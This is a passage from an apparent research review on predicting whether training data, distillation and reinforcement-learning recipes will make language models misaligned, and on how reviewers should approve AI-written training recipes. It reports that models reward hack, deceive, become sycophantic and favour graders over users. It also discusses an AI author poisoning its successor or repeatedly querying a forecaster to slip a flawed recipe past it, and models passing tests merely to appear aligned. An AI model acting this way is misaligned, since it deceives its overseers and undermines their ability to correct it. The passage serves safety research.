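The scores were quite stable. The correlation between the first and second scores was 0.96, although part of that reflects differences between behaviors, some of which are much easier to induce than others. Datasets could still fail the second time because many lie close to the threshold, and the collection includes only those that passed the first time, some of them by luck. The datasets that failed had only slightly weaker effects to begin with. Their median original score was 0.089, compared with 0.103 for those that passed again, so a tester couldn't easily tell from a first score whether an effect would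 return.

This is a good reason to report a trial's score, not just whether it passed, and to repeat the trial with several seeds. With a single run, an approver could miss about a third of effects like these, even if the proxy model were identical to the target model.

Most of the datasets change several behaviors at once. In the same sample, 96% of the datasets whose intended effect returned also induced at least one of the other 17 behaviors. On average they induced four others, or 2.2 excluding the three most common behaviors. A trial that tests only for the suspected behavior would miss most of these side effects.

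### The same data in different models

Other studies have compared how strongly different models react to the same data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior with 3,202 test items, excluding any item from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

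For each behavior, the score is the rise as a share of the room left for it to rise:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of answers before training and 70% after, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. These are the averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
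| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Model size explains little of the difference. Qwen3-8B reacted slightly more than Qwen3-32B, and Ministral, which reacted most, has 14 billion parameters. A trial on Ministral would have greatly overestimated the damage to any of the other models, while a trial on Qwen3.8-27B would have suggested that all 13 datasets were safe.

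Ministral, at one extreme, also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B, at the other, has an unusual design in which 48 of the 64 layers process word order without ordinary attention. The training method adjusts only parts of each layer and left that mechanism untouched, so it may have had less influence on this model. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset.

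These differences conflict less than they seem to with Ye and colleagues' transfer results, which concern whether a behavior rose at all. Deception, for example, rose in all eight of these models, and the models differ mainly in how much it rose. A small trial may therefore be fairly good at showing that a dataset has some effect but poor at showing how large the effect will be in another model.

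The choice of test questions can also hide an effect. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues popularized. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviors. The questions measure the overall level of misalignment reasonably well (their rank correlation with the average Δ is 0.84), but an approver who relied on them could easily miss a model that had become deceptive.

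Harmless data can also affect similar models very differently. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and recorded the share that received a harmful response:

| Model | Before | After 1,000 random examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 26.3% | 61.8% |
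| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0% | 26.3% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 36.8% | 23.8% |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, training Llama 3 on the full Alpaca data nearly doubled the rate on this test and raised it from 3.5% to 21.5% on another, which contradicts their statement that the training caused no obvious drop in safety. Llama 3 was still harmed far less than the other two models. Llama 3.1, its direct successor and the same size, did as badly as Qwen, so models from the same family don't always react alike.

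The middle column suggests that trials on a sample of the data can mislead. Llama 3 appeared to be the most vulnerable of the three models with 1,000 examples but was the least vulnerable with 10,000. The figures for 1,000 examples are averages over three random samples, but the paper doesn't report repeats for the larger runs, so some of this reversal could be chance. With Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, all three models gave harmful responses to about 80% of the requests, but several of the Dolly results are identical for two of the models, which suggests a copying error.

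The same dataset can affect even a single model differently at different stages of pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at various points. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. An early copy of the target model may therefore be a poor proxy for it.

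### What a small model may be too weak to show

The clearest case of a small trial run missing a side effect is broad misalignment from training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no misalignment in their smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their largest model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, lost an average of 3.7 points on their ten-point alignment scale. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and loss of alignment was 0.67. Someone who tested the dataset only on an eight-billion-parameter model would have approved it for the largest model too.

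This is compatible with the weak effect of size that Domingues and colleagues found. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, while the correlation Schreiber and Goldstein found depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion. Size may have little effect in the range where most researchers work but a large effect above it.

Whether a small model shows broad misalignment also depends on the data. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, including the small ones, consistent with what Turner and colleagues saw in an even smaller model. Part of the reason may be that bad medical advice is closer to the subject of test questions about safety and harm. But the larger models still changed more, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and damage. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Chua and others in which, after training on bad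 medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version did so 0–9% of the time. For data like this, a trial run on a small model can reveal the problem but will probably understate it.

Sycophancy may be another trait that very small models fail to show. Domingues and colleagues found that sycophancy rose by only 0.005 in Gemma-3-4B, compared with 0.116 in Gemma-3-12B, even though the two models were about equally misaligned overall. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models with one run per dataset, and Qwen3-8B became slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B.

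Useful help with chemical or biological weapons seems hard to induce with the datasets Domingues and colleagues used, at any model size they tested. It rose by only 0.02 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.04 in Qwen3-8B, the two smallest models. We might expect small models to understate traits that require knowledge, as this one does, but the rise was only 0.08 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Small models are better at revealing some other changes. The Alpaca results show that a model with seven or eight billion parameters can lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning and had mainly become more compliant, which a small model can easily learn to do. In DSSE-1, even models with one to three billion parameters picked up personas, preferences and emotional outbursts.

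Untruthfulness appears in small models as well. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models trained on insecure code with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, including both runs of Llama-3.1-8B, while general misalignment appeared in only seven. Only 5 of the 15 affected combinations showed both problems, which suggests that they are partly independent and that a drop in a small model's truthfulness may not predict broader misalignment in a large one.

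A small model may also deteriorate less because it was less aligned to begin with. Schreiber and Goldstein found that initially better-aligned models deteriorated more after training on insecure code, even after controlling for size. They note that these models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. If the pattern holds, a roughly trained proxy could make a dataset look safer than it would be for a carefully aligned target model.

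The trial also has to use the same training settings as the real run. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with 3% of the default learning rate, the model kept 97.7% of the coding skill it was meant to learn, but 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. A trial with a lower learning rate than the real run could therefore hide most of the side effect even though the proxy learned the task.

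None of these trials tested whether a model would sabotage a long task or behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Both probably require planning and situational awareness that a model with a few billion parameters lacks, so finding neither behavior in a small proxy would be very weak evidence that the larger model won't show them.

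## What the dataset leaves undetermined

A forecaster who has read every training example can still predict wrongly, because the trained model's behavior also depends on chance, the training settings, the model or grader that supervises the training, and what the model learned in earlier stages.

### One dataset, many possible models

Each training run draws one model from a distribution of models that the same data could produce. The retraining results of Schreiber and Goldstein and of Ye and colleagues showed that a dataset can cause misbehavior in one run but not in another.

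A forecast of the average hides these differences. Suppose dataset A always produces a model that misbehaves in 5% of its answers. With one seed in ten, dataset B produces a model that misbehaves in 50% of its answers, and with the other nine it produces a model that never misbehaves. The average is 5% for both. An approver who can tolerate a rate of up to 10% could safely allow A, but B has a one-in-ten chance of producing a model far above that limit. There is a 73% chance that three trial runs on B would all show no misbehavior.

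Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that data attribution should predict the whole distribution. Let P(D) be the distribution of some measured output over many runs on dataset D. They define the influence of an example z as

Δ( P(D), P(D without z) )

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. If Δ is the difference in means, this is the ordinary notion of influence. If Δ is the difference in variances, it identifies examples that make the outcome more or less predictable. A third option, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it responds to any change in shape.

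These measures can pick out different examples. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed it only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs. With a network trained on images of handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted which examples they could remove to reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. The LDS doesn't measure how well a method predicts such changes in variance, because it compares only averages over seeds.

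Their method can't give the distribution for a new dataset, because it starts with models already trained on the data and estimates how each would have turned out without certain examples. They also tested it only on small networks.

Estimating the chance of a bad result for a new dataset requires several training runs, because error bars based on the test questions leave out the variation between runs. To include it, Nadaf measured the variation between seeds for the datasets with more than one run and assumed it was the same for the rest. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 for the model's average shift on misaligned answers and 0.33 for its shift on aligned ones, but only 0.18 for the gap between the two. If the two shifts had varied independently, the gap's standard deviation would have been about 0.39. The seed apparently moves both shifts in the same direction, which makes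 the gap a better target for a forecast than either shift alone.

Ordinary word prediction varies much less. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three types of small language model on the same web text, with six seeds each. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' probabilities for words in new sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between models of different types. Three properties of a word explained up to 98% of the variance in such probabilities: how common it is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. The training text largely determines these properties, which helps explain why loss is so much easier to forecast than misbehavior.

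### Settings that change the result

Some training settings may matter mainly because they determine how thoroughly the model learns the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five types of learning-rate schedule, some of which raised and lowered the rate repeatedly. They looked for a run with both lower training loss and better alignment than another, which would suggest it had learned the advice without the broad misalignment. The largest such difference in alignment was small and kept shrinking as they enlarged the evaluation, so it was probably mostly noise.

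If this holds more widely, a forecaster could use a single prediction of the final training loss instead of several settings. But that prediction might have to be very precise, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's run with a low learning rate, GPT-4o's misalignment fell far more than its coding skill.

Extra passes over the data can also defeat a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalizes certain internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. The method worked well for one epoch (a full pass over the data), but misalignment eventually returned with continued training. The longer runs used a constant learning rate equal to the average rate in the one-epoch runs, so a higher learning rate in the first epoch probably doesn't explain the difference. A good result from a one-epoch trial therefore may not hold for three epochs.

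The length of a run can determine which problem appears. *Emergent Misalignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint of its fine-tuning runs. With medical data, the model began hallucinating roughly 18–22 checkpoints before it showed malicious traits. With math data, hallucination rose but malicious traits never appeared.

The recipe also specifies which weights the run may change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, but many researchers save memory by training an adapter, usually of a type called LoRA. This leaves a layer's original weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

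W′ = W + BA

A rank-32 adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, and can change the layer's output in only 32 directions. This might limit side effects or make it harder for the model to confine a change to one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained only adapters, so their results don't settle the question. An adapter can also leave important parts of a model untouched, as may have happened with Qwen3.8-27B in the study by Domingues and colleagues.

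### The same text with a different teacher

In distillation, a model learns from another model's predictions, and those predictions can matter more than the text in the dataset.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teacher models misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful data of one kind, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the same original model as their teachers and trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways:

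- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers.
- **Off-policy distillation.** The student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token in those answers.
- **On-policy distillation.** The student writes its own answers, and the teacher reports how likely it would have been to choose each token.

For the first two methods, a language model removed any misaligned answers from the training text. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on general or math prompts. The share was 6.7% before training and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

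| Training method | General prompts | Math prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With general prompts, the choice of method changed the result by up to 14 points, although each method had the same number of training steps and its own tuned learning rate. The choice of prompts mattered even more. The math set passed on much less of the misalignment than the general set, despite having over six times as many examples.

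A student model can pick up misalignment from its teacher even when the training text is correct. In one test, the student trained on correct reference solutions to math problems while matching a misaligned teacher's probabilities for each token. Afterward, it gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher from the model that wrote the text. They used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one made with bad medical tutoring and the other with bad summaries of sports text. Each served as the teacher for answers written by itself and by the other. These are the students' average rates of misaligned answers on four kinds of prompt:

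| Teacher | Text from the medical tutoring model | Text from the sports summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring model | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summary model | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher shifted the result by at least 35 points, while changing the text shifted it by less than four. A forecaster who had only the text would have missed the larger effect. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights, as these students and teachers had, so an unrelated teacher would probably have a smaller effect.

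In on-policy distillation, the student generates the training text as it trains, so no one can read it beforehand. Reading the text during training isn't enough to predict the student's behavior either. When researchers removed misaligned answers as they appeared and trained on the remaining 80–85%, the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

### When the model writes its own training data

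Reinforcement learning takes this further, because a grader replaces the teacher and the model has to discover for itself what earns a high score. In the simplest version, the average update to the weights points in the direction

E[ r(y) ∇log p(y) ]

where y is an answer that the model has just written, r(y) is its reward and p(y) is the model's probability of writing it. The average is over the model's own current answers, so each update changes the data for the next one.

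Without a fixed set of answers to read, a forecaster has to predict which behaviors the grader would reward, whether the model will find them, and what else it will learn if it does. Chance plays a large part in whether it finds them. Suppose a model cheats an average of once in every 10,000 attempts and cheating earns full marks. The chance that it cheats at least once is 39% in 5,000 attempts and over 99% in 50,000. Two short runs could easily turn out differently because the model cheated in only one of them.

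In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied whether models that learn reward hacking also become misaligned elsewhere. Reward hacking means exploiting a grader instead of doing the task. They wanted to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment with open models, so they trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems and deliberately left three ways to cheat the tests. Some models learned about these exploits from a prompt that also told them not to use them. Others learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning began.

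Someone inspecting the environments would have seen that cheating was possible, but not which models would learn to do it. With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings, although one Olmo model later stopped cheating in one run. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

It was even harder to predict whether misalignment would follow. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model became significantly more misaligned after learning to cheat from the documents. GPT-OSS-120B, which received both the documents and the prompt, became significantly less misaligned. Most of the increase in the Olmo models came from one test, called Frame Colleague. These are the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's rates of misaligned behavior on that test:

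| Source of information about the hacks | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 65% | 39% |
| Documents and prompt | 44% | 71% |

With the same tasks and rewards, the rate differed by about 26 points between seeds, and the seed with the higher rate in one setting had the lower rate in the other. These figures may overstate a run's typical result, because Golechha and colleagues usually tested a checkpoint from just after cheating peaked. They also trained control models on the same problems with the cheats disabled, and the control for this Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating can't account for all of the rise.

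### Forecasts made after the run has started

The course of a reinforcement learning run is hard to predict even after the run has begun. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the first 20% of a real training run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code. The models predicted the rest of the curve. These curves usually showed the loss or, in reinforcement learning, the average reward.

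The researchers scored the forecasts by skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last observed value. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a skill of 0.65 means an error 35% as large as that of repeating the last value. A negative skill means the forecast did worse than repeating the last value.

On fine-tuning runs, the best models had a skill of 0.63–0.65, compared with 0.55 for a curve-fitting method given no information about the experiment. On reinforcement learning runs, the six commercial models ranged from −0.15 to 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on fine-tuning and the worst of the six on reinforcement learning, so skill on one kind of training doesn't guarantee skill on the other. Access to the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43, which suggests that details of the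 environment contain some useful information.

These forecasts rely on the start of a run's curve, which an approver deciding whether the run may begin doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues came closer to the approver's situation when they gave models only a run's settings. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol could put runs from the same source in order. In a separate test, models again saw the first 20% of each curve, this time for 72 runs of a small model. In half of the runs, a code change froze some of the weights after that first 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual rise was 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change under different seeds and settings, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

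A good forecast of the reward would also give little information about how the model earns it. In Golechha and colleagues' environments, passing the tests by cheating earned the same reward as solving the problem, so the reward could rise smoothly while the model learned to cheat. Warnings of outright failure are also weak. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, almost no method caught half of the runs that later failed. The only exception was a threshold on a quantity that the researchers had also used to label many of the failures.

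### How earlier stages change the effect of later data

Fine-tuning data acts on a model that pretraining has already shaped. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much this matters by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI. Each then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, for example when an AI system has to design its own successor. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning:

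| Pretraining data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers based the added text on the article questions but not the textbook ones, so the fall from 40% to 6% shows that the benefit extended to new scenarios. The higher figures, such as 45% and 51%, are harder to interpret because a model choosing at random would score 50%, so they may partly reflect a failure to understand the questions.

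All four models then went through identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on more text about aligned AI. A forecaster with only the fine-tuning data would have had to make the same forecast for both models.

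The effects of pretraining and fine-tuning aren't additive. The model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI was the worst of the four before fine-tuning, but afterward it was better than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. When they added such text only late in pretraining, it could leave a lasting increase in misalignment, so whether the text helps or harms can depend on when it appears in training.

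Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so the team could not repeat the runs with other seeds. They argue that language-model training is fairly stable across seeds. The results of Michaelov and colleagues support this for word prediction, but not for choices between aligned and misaligned actions. The gap between 34% and 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, though smaller differences could be due to chance. The study also did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, now a standard stage at leading developers.

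Better pretraining doesn't necessarily protect a model from bad data later. Tice and colleagues found that adding text about aligned AI to the pretraining data did not reduce emergent misalignment.

Askin and colleagues measured an interaction between stages under tighter control. They invented tasks with two possible answer rules and arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained a small model from scratch, taught it the aligned rule everywhere, then taught it the misaligned rule for one task in one subject area and measured how far that rule spread to other areas. They varied the share of pretraining examples that followed the misaligned rule from 32.5% to 100%. Across that range, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. A forecaster who had measured the effect of the pretraining mix only on the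 easiest task would have badly underestimated its effect on the hardest.

*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, which appears to be the conference version of the same study, concludes more broadly that the composition of pretraining data shapes later misalignment. The experiment supports this for some tasks, but its "misaligned" answers are arbitrary patterns with no harmful content. Evidence of a similar link in real language models is weaker. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 between how harmless a model's answers were right after pretraining and after narrow fine-tuning had misaligned it.

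Before a fine-tuning run, the starting model's weights already reflect the effects of earlier training stages. Trial runs on copies of that model therefore include those effects, even if nobody understands them. If the recipe starts with pretraining, there is no such model to test, so a forecaster has to use experience with other models to predict how the stages will combine.

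## Forecasts as evidence for approving an AI-built recipe

Suppose an AI system has designed the training recipe for the next model. It chose or wrote the data, built the graders and set the order of stages. The approvers can accept the recipe, reject it or send it back for revision. They can't test the model before it is trained, so they must rely on the recipe itself, small trials and forecasts.

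They may also have reason to doubt the recipe's author. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the risk that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. A training recipe is an obvious place to do it. (Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.) An honest author can also write a harmful recipe by mistake, as Anthropic apparently did with the business training for Claude Opus 4.7.

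### The case for forecasting first

Testing a finished model can catch problems before release, but only after the developer has trained it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal test results. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and would push ahead on tasks without asking permission.

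Chen and colleagues argue that forecasts would let developers revise a recipe cheaply and quickly, before a misaligned model exists. The usual remedies come later and take longer. A developer can trace the failure to particular data and train again, or add safety training. Safety training may overfit to the tests that revealed the problem or, in the worst case, teach the model to hide its misalignment.

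Outsiders could use forecasts too. Chen and colleagues mention auditors who examine a developer's training process, as well as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, developers would publish their training data but not their weights, so outsiders could read the data without being able to run the model.

### What a 70% forecaster is worth

In Chen and colleagues' test set, 22% of cases turned out badly. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time on both bad and harmless cases, which is close to the decomposed forecaster's result, about two in five of its warnings are correct.

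An all-clear from the forecaster still leaves about an 11% chance that the proposal would produce the failure. Out of 1,000 proposals, 220 would produce the failure and 780 would not. The forecaster clears 66 of the 220 and 546 of the 780, so 66 of the 612 proposals it clears would produce the failure.

The same update is shorter in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

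odds after the forecast = odds before × P(forecast | bad) / P(forecast | harmless)

The risk starts at 22%, which is odds of 0.22/0.78, or 0.28. A warning multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which gives 0.66, or a risk of 40%. An all-clear multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, which gives 0.12, or a risk of 11%.

Whether 11% is low enough depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose that holding back a sound recipe costs $1 million in delay, approving a bad one costs $5 million, and holding back a bad one costs nothing. The approver should then approve a recipe after an all-clear, when the expected cost is about $540,000 for approval and $890,000 for holding back. After a warning, approval has an expected cost of about $2 million, compared with about $600,000 for holding back, so the approver should hold the recipe back.

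If approving a bad recipe costs $50 million, approval after an all-clear costs an expected $5.4 million, and the approver should hold the recipe back whatever the forecast. A forecast of this quality changes the decision only if a bad approval costs between 1.5 and 8.3 times as much as a needless delay. The ratio is probably well above 8.3 for a model that might deceive the people who use it to run a company's research. In that case, a forecast can help the approver decide which recipes to inspect first, but an all-clear is not enough to approve one.

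An approver can ask for a more cautious forecaster. With an AUROC of 0.80 and roughly normally distributed scores, a forecaster could catch 90% of the bad cases, but it would have to warn about 62% of all proposals, and about 6% of the proposals it cleared would still be bad. Lowering that share to 1% without more false alarms than in the original example would require catching 97.5% of the bad cases.

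The starting risk matters as much as the forecaster. The 22% comes from a benchmark in which researchers deliberately added bad examples to some of the datasets, so it is not an estimate of how often a developer's recipes go wrong. The table applies the same 70% forecaster to other starting risks:

| Risk before the forecast | After a warning | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
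| 22% | 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |

An approver who thinks the author is probably trustworthy might start near the top row of the table. One who has caught the author hiding something should start much lower, where even an all-clear leaves a risk that few people would accept.

These figures are for one failure mode at a time, and Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 16. If each had an 11% risk after an all-clear and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. The true figure is lower because a dataset that causes one failure tends to cause others. But it is probably still well above 11%, so an approver who sees 16 all-clears could easily underestimate the overall risk.

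A probability is more useful than a plain warning because the approver can distinguish a 3% risk from a 15% one. The best forecaster's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about five percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for frontier models asked directly. The best forecaster's error is small enough to separate high risks from moderate ones, but too large for an approver whose limit is 1%.

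### From predicted behavior to values

So far, a "bad" case has meant that a model does worse on a particular test. Approvers also care about the model's values, which they have to infer from the predicted test results.

Someone has to choose which tests a forecaster predicts, and those tests can miss important failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how a model trained for long-running tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model. A forecaster that had correctly predicted all of those evaluation results would have given no warning of the failures.

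Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause misalignment of any kind. The developer could check such a forecaster by leaving some failure modes out of its training records and seeing whether it still flags the datasets that cause them. Chen and colleagues haven't tried this yet. If the forecaster worked and flagged a dataset, the approver would know that something was likely to go wrong, but not what to look for.

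A model can also pass a test for reasons unrelated to good values. When Chen and colleagues built their multiple-choice questions, they gave each one to three frontier models, ten times per model, and dropped it if any model chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also means that capable models can usually identify the answers the test counts as aligned, so a model could choose those answers just to appear aligned.

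Suppose there is a 10% chance that a recipe will produce a model with bad values, that models with good values always pass the test, and that models with bad values pass it half the time. Even a perfect forecast that the model will pass lowers the risk only from 10% to about 5%. If models with bad values pass 95% of the time, the risk falls only to about 9.5%, so the forecast adds almost no evidence for approving the recipe.

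Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers understand its reasoning too poorly to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. If either condition fails, tests can find evidence of the model's goals, and a forecast of those tests is informative. A predicted pass is least informative for models that can meet both conditions.

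A model may also pass for more ordinary reasons. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work with OpenAI has shown that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Such a model could do well on any test that resembles its training and behave differently where it sees no grader.

Approvers should give a predicted failure more weight than a predicted pass, because a failure is evidence about the model's dispositions, while a pass is mostly evidence about the test. A model that will tell users to put all their savings into risky investments has something wrong with it, even if the cause is incompetence or a habit of agreeing.

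The forecaster's training is another weak point. Chen and colleagues kept their formula simple because more flexible ones fitted the weaker models too closely and did worse on the stronger ones. But those stronger models include GPT-4.1, which is far less capable than the models developers are training in late 2026. For a frontier model, the forecaster has to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked, and more capable models will probably be better at recognizing and manipulating tests.

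An approver can assess the model's values more directly by asking what the recipe would reward. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make, the first being that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. People can check much of this before a run starts, for example by seeing whether a grader would give full marks to an answer that conceals a mistake. This evidence doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves in tests, but it is incomplete because the same rewards can produce very different models, as Golechha and colleagues found.

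### When the author can try again

All the figures above assume that the author didn't choose the recipe with the forecaster in mind. An AI author that can query the forecaster may write many versions and submit the one with the best forecast.

It doesn't have to be malicious for this to cause trouble. Suppose a recipe has a real flaw that the author hasn't understood. Each time it gets a warning, the author makes changes that don't touch the flaw, and each new version has an independent 30% chance of getting past the forecaster. A sound recipe has a 70% chance per version. If the author stops at the first all-clear, the approver's risk after seeing one is:

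| Versions the author can try | Flawed recipes that get an all-clear | Risk after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 11% |
| 3 | 66% | 16% |
| 10 | 97% | 21.5% |

After ten attempts, the all-clear has lost nearly all of its value, because the risk is almost back to the original 22%. Real versions of a recipe resemble each other, so the forecaster's errors are not independent and the all-clear would probably lose its value more slowly. Some revisions will also fix the flaw, but the approver can't tell from the forecast whether the author fixed it or only got past the forecaster.

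An AI author that learns from its attempts can do worse damage because it learns to exploit the forecaster's mistakes, as the proposer trained by Lin and colleagues did. Their forecaster predicted performance, but the problem doesn't seem specific to performance forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest using a forecaster to reward a model that generates training data, so that the model learns to write data forecast to produce safe behavior. This would create the same problem for safety unless the developer keeps testing the results and correcting the forecaster.

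Nobody has measured how well these forecasters do against an author that is trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues' bad examples were meant to slip past a safety reviewer, but the model that wrote them wasn't optimizing against the forecaster. The 70% figure could therefore be far too high when the author is misaligned.

A favorable forecast is weakest as evidence when it comes from the AI that wrote the recipe. An honest AI will probably miss the same flaws in review that it missed while writing, and a dishonest one can give whatever probability will get the recipe approved. Its favorable forecast therefore adds little to the fact that it submitted the recipe, though a warning from it would be well worth acting on. Using a second copy of the same model as the forecaster is not much better, since it would likely miss the same flaws.

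### Keeping a forecast informative

Approvers can withhold a forecaster from the author and use it once, on the final version. In the example with ten attempts, an all-clear from a second 70% forecaster that makes independent errors would bring the risk back down from 21.5% to about 11%. The second forecaster should use a different method, or at least a different underlying model, to make independent errors more likely. The approvers also have to limit resubmissions, because every rejection gives the author some information about the withheld forecaster. They should ask how many versions the author tried before this one.

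Approvers can also require the author and any other forecasters to register their predictions before the run. Each forecast would state the probability of failure, the exact test and the result that counts as a failure. Someone other than the author would score it afterward. A forecaster that understates the probability of failure to get recipes approved would then build up a bad record.

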